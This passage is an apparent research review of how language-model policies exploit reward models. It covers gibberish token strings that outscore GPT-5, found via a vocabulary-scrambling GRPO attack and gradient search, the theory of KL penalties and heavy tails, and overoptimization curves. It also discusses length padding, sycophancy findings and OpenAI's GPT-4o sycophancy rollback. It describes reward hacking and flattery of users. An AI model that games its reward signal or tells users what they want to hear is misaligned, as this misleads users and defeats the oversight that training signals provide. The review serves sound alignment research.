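Fort attributes the success of such attacks to a mismatch between the dimensions of the input and the output. A typical image classifier takes in 150,528 numbers and assigns one of 1,000 classes, which is about 10 bits of output. With so many more directions than classes, the regions belonging to different classes lie close together, and a small change to an image can move it from one region to another. If so, inputs with fewer dimensions should be safer. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries $100 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 1{,}700$ bits. A 512 by 512 color image carries 6.3 million bits, about 3,700 times as many.

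However, Fort's attacker had to fix every token of a long sequence, whereas someone exploiting a reward model only has to raise one score. At the rate Fort measured for tokens, even setting all 16 bits of a score exactly would take only about 133 input bits, or 8 tokens. That rate may not carry over to reward models, but attacks on them also suggest that short strings can be enough. On the 70-billion-parameter reward model that Li and colleagues attacked, at least one four-token string (about 68 bits) worked every time. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), 100 optimized tokens raised one process reward model's score from 0.24 to 0.95, although the same method failed on another model. By Fort's argument, text reward models are also vulnerable because their inputs have far more bits than their outputs.

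A toy model shows that the difference in bits may matter little for whether exploits exist. Suppose the scores of all possible inputs were independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest of $N$ scores would then be about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, which is about 48 for the $2^{1700}$ possible texts and about 2,950 for all possible images. Images have 3,700 times as many bits, but their highest score is only 61 times as far above the average, and 48 standard deviations is already extremely high. Real scores are neither independent nor normally distributed that far from the average. But the example also shows why the difficulty of searching matters more than the highest possible score, because the best of 1,000 random texts would be only about 3 standard deviations above the average.

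### Most pixel bits do little

Counting raw bits also assumes that every bit is equally useful to an attacker. Fort's *Multi-attacks* (2023) provides a rough check for images. Fort optimized one perturbation of 224 by 224 pixels, added it to 160 different pictures, and made a classifier assign each picture to a class chosen at random from 1,000. The perturbation had 1.2 million raw bits and gave about 1,600 bits of control over the output. That is about 750 input bits per output bit, compared with 8.3 for tokens.

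At these rates, 100 tokens would control about 200 output bits and the image perturbation would control 1,600. The perturbation has about 700 times as many raw bits as the tokens but would control only 8 times as many output bits. That factor of 8 could be several times too low, because the two experiments used different networks and tasks, and 160 pictures may not be the limit. The number of pictures that Fort could attack at once grew only with the logarithm of the resolution, so a picture with four times as many pixels does not give an attacker four times as much control.

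Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, later replaced the raw dimension of the input with the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. To measure it, they started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network assigned a class such as "cat" with at least 90% confidence, and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard classifier of 32 by 32 pixel images, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20.

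A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to any given picture. In the paper's toy model, where the set is an ellipsoid, the squared distance to it from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Among 18 real classifiers, too, those with lower-dimensional sets withstood attacks better. The most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions and classified up to 71% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 0% for the standard network. All the classifiers took the same number of pixels as input, so pixel count can't explain the difference.

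Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. The reward models PickScore and HPSv2 were built from CLIP. Plain noise scored about 0.25 and real photographs about 0.3, but optimized images that still looked like noise scored above 0.6. These images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, even when the caption was gibberish. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers is a text counterpart to these images. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure the corresponding set for text, but they conjecture that exponentially many gibberish strings lead a language model to any given next token. Measuring that set would reveal more about the gap between text and images than counting bits does.

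### A weakness specific to discrete inputs

Discreteness may also create exploits. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin et al., 2021) starts from the fact that a large vocabulary contains many rare words. In a limited set of labeled reviews, "definitely" may by chance appear more often in positive ones, while "certainly" does not. A classifier that learns this chance correlation will score a review as more positive when an attacker replaces "certainly" with "definitely".

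The paper estimates how many such words to expect. Take $V$ words that in truth say nothing about the label, each making up at most a share $p$ of the text, and a training set of $D$ words. Call a word spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes exceeds $\gamma$. The expected number of spurious words is at least

$$V\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

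where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose there are 50,000 uninformative words, each appearing once per million words, and 10 million words of training data. Then $\sigma$ is about 0.32, and at least 700 of them will appear twice as often in the positive class purely by chance. With ten times as much data, the bound falls to practically zero.

In a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word, a few spurious words can outweigh the real evidence, and the paper bounds how many an attacker needs to insert. If a 100-word review contains ten informative words, each contributing 0.5 to the correct label, five insertions of the most misleading words are enough with 95% probability.

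Kuleshov and colleagues then attacked trained classifiers by swapping words for near-synonyms. Changing about 10% of the words in restaurant and other customer reviews cut one network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. Human readers classified the altered texts about as well as the originals. This shows that the weaknesses exist, but not that chance correlations cause them. The same attack cut accuracy on gene sequences from 94.6% to 8.9%, although DNA has an alphabet of only four letters. Rare tokens can't explain that result unless long combinations of letters play the same role. Training the gene classifier to withstand small changes to its embeddings raised its accuracy under attack to 33.9%, so part of the weakness lay in the continuous embedding space. Kuleshov and colleagues propose both chance correlations and the embedding space as sources of the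 weakness.

None of these classifiers was a reward model. Reward models start from language models that have seen rare words in far more text than any preference dataset contains, which may make chance correlations less harmful. Even so, a word that correlates with preference by chance should raise a reward model's score regardless of the question, which would fit GRM-Llama3-8B's high combined scores for "Belgium" and "Denise". Finding such words takes no gradients and little compute. An attacker can add each of 128,000 tokens to a few answers and keep those that consistently raise the score.

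## Does reinforcement learning avoid meaningless text because text is discrete?

Reward models give some meaningless strings very high scores, and Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find such strings. Yet language models trained with reinforcement learning seldom end up writing gibberish. Discreteness might explain this, because a policy that can't follow a gradient from one token to the next may never reach the strings that the reward model overrates. But the base model also gives nonsense a very low probability, and this prior alone could keep the policy away from those strings. Ordinary training combines discrete text with this prior, so separating their effects requires an experiment that keeps the text discrete but changes which strings the policy is likely to write.

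### Scrambling the policy's vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues did this by remapping tokens. Their policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes an answer to a prompt. A program then swaps every token for another, using a random permutation of the vocabulary that stays fixed throughout training. For example, "the dog" might become "lamp seven". The reward model scores the scrambled text as an answer to the original prompt, and training uses that score to make the policy's original tokens more or less likely.

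The permutation is one-to-one and leaves control tokens in place, so the policy can still produce any text. But the reward model now receives the policy's fluent writing as nonsense, and would receive English only if the policy wrote nonsense. The permutation changes only the prior and leaves the text as discrete as before.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses nothing but scores. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's score $R_i$ counts only in comparison with its group:

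$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero. They trained the policy on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, in batches of 64, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They then tested it on 100 prompts from another collection.

Before training, the scrambled answers scored −18.15 on average, well below random tokens, and 9 of 800 outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, they averaged 43.78, and all 800 outscored GPT-5's answers. For a test prompt that asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the policy repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "Enumeration" among fragments of several languages. This output scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

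In a second remapping, the policy and the reward model came from different families, and the program read the policy's token numbers with the reward model's tokenizer. A training pipeline would do the same if a developer forgot to convert the numbers. The researchers ran both remappings against two reward models. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of outputs that outscored GPT-5's answer.

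| Text scored | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Random permutation | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |
| Mismatched tokenizers | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |

With the random permutation, 48 of the attack's 57 failures on the Qwen model came from six prompts where all eight outputs failed. The mismatched tokenizers are a less clean test, because the program replaced every token ID beyond the end of the Llama vocabulary with the last valid one. That is probably why a reserved control token, which ordinary text never contains, fills much of the sample output.

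For the mismatched tokenizers and the Llama model, the researchers also truncated the trained policy's outputs at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the shortened versions. The shortest had negative scores. The average was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, but above 30 at the full 2,048. A cap on answer length would have stopped these strings, but it might not have stopped the attack, because training rewarded the policy for the scores of complete outputs, not shortened ones. The researchers did not score the last 256 tokens alone, so the jump could come from the length or from something near the end.

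This policy found nonsense exploits even though its tokens were discrete and it had no reward gradient. If ordinary policies don't find them, the more likely reason is the base model's prior and the KL penalty that keeps a policy close to it.

### When the KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied when a KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward model. They wrote the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. Whether the penalty can protect depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare in the base model's outputs. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and light otherwise.

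Suppose that the base model's outputs score zero on average and exceed $t$ with probability $p(t)$. A policy can copy the base model except that it produces outputs scoring above $t$ with probability $c/t$. Its average score is then at least about $c$, because it scores more than $t$ in a share $c/t$ of cases. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p(t)}$$

If $c = 10$ and the tail is heavy, with $p(t) = t^{-3}$, gaining 10 points requires a KL divergence of 0.16 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and only 0.0025 nats at $t = 100{,}000$. With a light tail, $p(t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires about 10 nats at both values of $t$.

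Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as one likes. The result applies to language models because they build a text one chosen token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text. If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the base model can hardly improve on it, so the score can grow without limit while quality stays about the same. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An earlier essay, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, points out that such a policy would be hard to detect, because it matches the base model most of the time and only rarely picks an output with an extreme score. The essay also notes that training need not produce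 such a policy, since many other policies have high scores too.

If the score is light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. In a simulation of best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, quality rose steadily when the error was normally distributed, but with most heavy-tailed errors it began to fall after 100 to 1,000 draws.

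Assuming that error is independent of quality is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. Selecting for ever higher scores then selects these middling outputs. Gibberish that outscores good answers violates the assumption more severely, because some of the largest errors then occur on the worst text.

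The basic argument about tails doesn't rely on tokens, so it also applies to image generators. Texts of limited length and pictures with 256 brightness levels both form finite sets, and no finite set of outputs has a heavy tail in the strict sense. In practice, the argument depends on whether the tail looks heavy over the range a policy can reach.

### Are the tails of real reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each of two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The result for Llama's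 texts matters most because a policy starts from a language model, not from random tokens.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To see what heavy tails would do, the researchers raised the scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept the original signs. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes extreme scores count for far more. They then trained a small language model on the altered scores with a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model to score its answers. The training reward kept rising, while the stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed.

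Tails may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated them separately for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, and found some light and some heavy. But the scores were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail here means that many answers score close to the maximum. That is compatible with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found.

### What a nonsense string costs

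Sampling gives little information about the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings directly. They ran accelerated coordinate gradient, a faster variant of the greedy coordinate gradient algorithm, for 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens. The best string scored 2.2377 on Starling. Its log-probability under Llama 2 7B-chat was −1,339.7, or about −10 per token. Picking each token at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4 per token.

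A policy that outputs this string in a share $\alpha$ of its answers, and otherwise behaves like the base model, has a KL divergence of about $\alpha(\log \alpha - \log q)$, where $q$ is the string's probability under the base model. For $\alpha = 1\%$ this is

$$0.01 \times (-4.6 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

The paper reports an average score gain of 0.0257. Its printed formula subtracts 0.3329 as the base model's average score, which would give a gain of only 0.0190. An average of −0.3329 would give the reported gain, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign. Either way, the policy gains only a few hundredths of a point for 13 nats.

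By the usual formula, best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million draws also has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. If scores are normally distributed, as they roughly were for Llama's texts, the best of those draws would score about 5 standard deviations above the average. A nonsense string that appeared in 1% of answers would have to score 500 standard deviations above the average to raise it by the same amount.

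Best-of-n is a fair baseline because few methods achieve a higher reward at the same KL divergence. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that it comes close to the best possible policy for long texts, though only for a simplified language model that picks each token independently and a reward that adds up over tokens. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) dropped those assumptions and showed how to use samples from the base model to estimate the highest possible reward at each KL divergence. Best-of-n with up to 10,000 draws came close to this limit on a summarization task and a safety task, while GRPO and PPO, another common policy-gradient method, stayed well below it.

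### A weak search and a strong one

Kwa and colleagues' search on Starling found a string only 2.6 points above the base model's average, while Zhang and colleagues found strings 26 points above GPT-5's answers. The reward models and their scales differ, but the searches also differ greatly. Kwa and colleagues tried three candidate tokens per position on short strings and spent about eight hours on one graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, scoring 512 outputs at every step. Kwa and colleagues note that more than $10^{2000}$ strings are possible and that a stronger search might find heavier tails.

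Random sampling is an even weaker way to find high-scoring meaningless text. When Zhang and colleagues scored eight random strings per prompt on the Llama model, the best and worst differed by 1.8 points on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. The trained policy's outputs therefore scored more than 70 standard deviations above the average random string. No practical number of random draws would have found them, so ordinary scores across 30,000 random strings are no evidence that such outputs do not exist.

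A better exploit is not necessarily more probable under an ordinary language model, however. Zhang and colleagues don't report how probable their strings are under an ordinary, unscrambled model. If the figure were also −10 nats per token, a string of 2,048 tokens would have a log-probability of about −20,000. Using it in 1% of answers would add about 205 nats to the policy's distance from that model, but would raise the average score by only 0.26 points for a policy that otherwise scored as well as GPT-5. The two papers are therefore compatible: high-scoring nonsense exists, which the weak search could not show, but training that penalizes distance from an ordinary language model gives a policy little incentive to use it.

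The KL divergence required may be lower than these figures suggest. Repetitive strings become predictable once a pattern has started, and at 2 nats per token the same 1% would require about 41 nats. The calculation also covers a single string, whereas a policy can spread its probability over all the strings that work. If $10^{100}$ strings were as good and as probable as the one found for Starling, always writing one of them would require 1,110 nats instead of 1,340. Best-of-n would still achieve a much larger gain with far less divergence.

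### Nobody scrambles the vocabulary in ordinary training

The remapping experiment exaggerates the danger in practice, because developers don't pass a policy's output through a random permutation, and a policy learns only from what it writes. At 512 outputs per step, a string that the policy writes once in a million outputs appears about once in 2,000 steps, but a string with a log-probability of −1,340 will never appear.

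Fluent answers also start with good scores. A few misplaced tokens would probably lower those scores, so training would reverse the first steps toward gibberish. The scrambled policy started at −18.15, so it had no good score to lose. Training an unscrambled policy without a KL penalty would have shown how much protection the prior gives on its own, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this. Such a policy might end in stock phrases rather than random tokens, as the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues did.

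However, the prior offers less protection when a series of small, rewarded changes leads from fluent text to nonsense. Kwa and colleagues deliberately created such a path by training a policy based on Pythia 1B on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL penalty to keep the policy near a target divergence. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it wrote little else, and its reward passed one billion. The bonus was artificial, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented this result. Still, the policy started from ordinary text and reached nonsense one token at a time, using only scores.

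A KL penalty is also only as protective as its prior. Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated the remapping attack with mismatched tokenizers, a smaller policy, answers of up to 512 tokens, and a KL penalty. The reward still rose as the policy moved away from its starting point. The penalty compared the policy's tokens with the base model's before the remapping, so it discouraged unusual writing by the policy but not the nonsense that reached the reward model.

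In the same experiment they replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which for order 2 is

$$D_2\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\phi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so an extreme output adds little to the divergence if the policy rarely produces it. The Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a single enormous ratio dominates the result. If a policy produces the string found on Starling in 1% of answers, the KL divergence is 13 nats and the Rényi divergence is about 1,330.

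A second reward model's scores for the decoded text rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but rose and leveled off under the Rényi penalties. Zhang, Li and colleagues count this as an improvement. However, the second reward model was also scoring remapped text, so its higher scores may only mean that the text exploited its errors too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Rényi penalties limit extreme scores than that they preserve quality.

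### Weaker penalties and longer training

The best policy under a KL penalty contains the factor $e^{R/\beta}$, so an error in the score has an exponential effect. If the reward model overrates an output by 2 points, the error makes that output more likely relative to others by a factor of about 7 at $\beta = 1$, 500 million at $\beta = 0.1$, and $10^{86}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a formula for the loss in true reward that contains the same exponential factor. They conclude that a flawed reward model does more damage when its errors are larger or the penalty is weaker.

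Even so, the penalty would have to be very weak before training favored nonsense. Suppose that a fluent answer of 133 tokens has a log-probability of −100. The string found on Starling is then 1,240 nats less likely and scores about 2.6 points more than average, so it becomes as likely as an average fluent answer only when $\beta$ falls to about 0.002. For the strings that Zhang and colleagues found, at −10 nats per token, $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.001. Fluent answers with above-average scores also become more likely as the penalty weakens, and they would remain more likely than the nonsense at even lower values of $\beta$.

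With no penalty, the policy with the highest reward writes only the highest-scoring text, which is almost certainly gibberish for the reward models in the remapping experiment. Whether training reaches that policy depends on what the policy samples along the way. With a penalty, longer training brings the policy closer to the best trade-off between reward and divergence, where further changes would not improve the trade-off. Without one, the policy keeps changing as long as some of its outputs score higher than others. Each change also alters what the policy is likely to write next, so the base model determines only where the search starts, and training can reach outputs that the base model would never have produced.

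The prior gives much less protection against exploits that the base model already writes. If one in a hundred of the base model's answers is padded, a policy can pad every answer with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model, compared with 1,340 nats for always writing the nonsense string.

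## How do language models trained on human feedback exploit text reward models?

Language models trained on human feedback mostly exploit reward models with fluent answers, such as ones that are padded or that agree with whatever the user believes.

### The overoptimization curves

Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers had the gold model pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold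 model.

The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how much the reward model's errors reduce later gains. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the gold score peaks 0.9 standard deviations above its starting point at 9 nats, or about 22,000 draws. If $\beta$ doubles, the peak is half as high and comes after 25 draws. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines more gradually.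 Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not increase exploitation, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

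Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. It is also less useful for comparing text with images, unless both experiments use the same optimizer.

The fall in the gold score says something about the reward models' errors. If the error were independent of quality and both were normally distributed, then a fixed share of any gain in score would be real:

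$$\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in score}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If quality and the reward model's errors had equal variances, half of every gain would be real, and quality would never decline. Because it did decline, the errors must have been larger or more one-sided on the outputs that optimization favored. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike those in the training data. They give the example of a reward model trained only on data in which length accompanied quality, which keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

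Best-of-n with 60,000 draws can make a type of answer at most 60,000 times more common, so token strings as improbable as those from gradient-based searches can't explain the decline. The decline must have come largely from answers that a language model fine-tuned on human demonstrations would ordinarily write.

### What later experiments confirmed and amended

The same shape appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline, and may have made it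 worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained on its choices had 0.6 to 4 billion. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of training data, and Aouad and colleagues supplied one. In a simplified setting where the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that no policy can gain more than

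$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model cannot raise this limit. The logarithm grows very slowly. Even if every answer suited every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

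In the experiments, the highest gold score also grew slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or use human preferences.

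Other attempts to build a better reward model have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues describe studies in which retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the last. They also report that reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tests than those that score directly, but that this advantage often reversed once a policy was trained against them. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it withstands optimization.

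### Longer answers

The best-documented way that policies exploit text reward models is by writing longer answers. Overoptimization curves don't identify such habits, because they show only how much quality a policy loses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic preferences between chatbot replies). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Any remaining gain came from the shift to longer answers.

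They also replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer's length was to a target. The table shows win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, using a set of language models in place of human raters.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
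| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate when picking the longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from length. In all three settings, a reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated raters may favor long answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, training on the length-only reward produced shorter answers than picking the longest of eight (an average of 118 tokens versus 141), yet won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length by adding description. When they removed the penalty on RLCD, the length-only reward's win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

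Quality did not fall as the score rose, since the longer answers won more often than the original ones. But the score rose for reasons that had little to do with content, and a policy could keep earning reward by adding words after they stopped being useful.

The preference data only slightly favoured longer answers. The longer answer won in 56% of the WebGPT pairs, which annotators labelled, 60% of the Stack pairs, which were ranked by votes, and 63% of the RLCD pairs, which were labelled synthetically. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the learned reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and the pairs they classified easily tended to be those where the longer answer had won. In their most confident mistakes, they also tended to score the longer answer higher.

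Removing the bias toward longer answers from the data did not reliably solve the problem. On WebGPT, it eliminated the correlation between length and reward but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained. It worked on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. Raising the KL penalty or leaving long answers out of training limited the increase in length but did not prevent it, and usually lowered the win rate.

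These reward models were small and inaccurate by current standards, and the 2024 study of direct alignment found that smaller models rely more on length. But the bias persists. Wang and colleagues cite newer work that found process reward models give longer reasoning steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. They also describe models that learn to generate repetitive thoughts and pointless self-corrections because these resemble careful reasoning.

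### Agreeing with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in five chatbots trained on human feedback. When a user asked whether a correct answer was really right, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

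To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to these labels to predict which answer annotators preferred. It was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the annotators also favored truthful answers.

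Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They took 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment, and compared the model's scores for a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful one. The reward model preferred the agreeing answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Some of the reward model's errors may therefore be learned from human errors, and collecting judgments from more people of the same kind would not remove them.

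Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 ordinary answers made the model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on their work to please them. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage.

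In another test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to write sycophantic answers and took 4,096 samples for each misconception. For about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, no sample was truthful, so even a perfect judge would have had to accept a sycophantic answer. The Claude 2 reward model ranked a sycophantic answer highest for about 75% of them. For about half of the hardest misconceptions, then, the reward model ranked a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

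*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right, when agreement is not an exploit. The data therefore seem to reward unwarranted agreement only in some cases, depending on the subject, the user's openness and how annotators made their choices.

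### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, recognized the problem by April 27, and changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

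OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this could happen, suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer −1 point and the users' signal gives it +2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores −0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores +0.2, and training begins to favor flattery even though neither signal has changed.

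OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, its other automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trials measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used, so they were a poor way to detect that the model had learned to please raters. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

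OpenAI's account describes a fluent exploit that reached a product with 500 million weekly users, but it is an early assessment by the company responsible. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish results that isolate the effect of each change.

### Goblins

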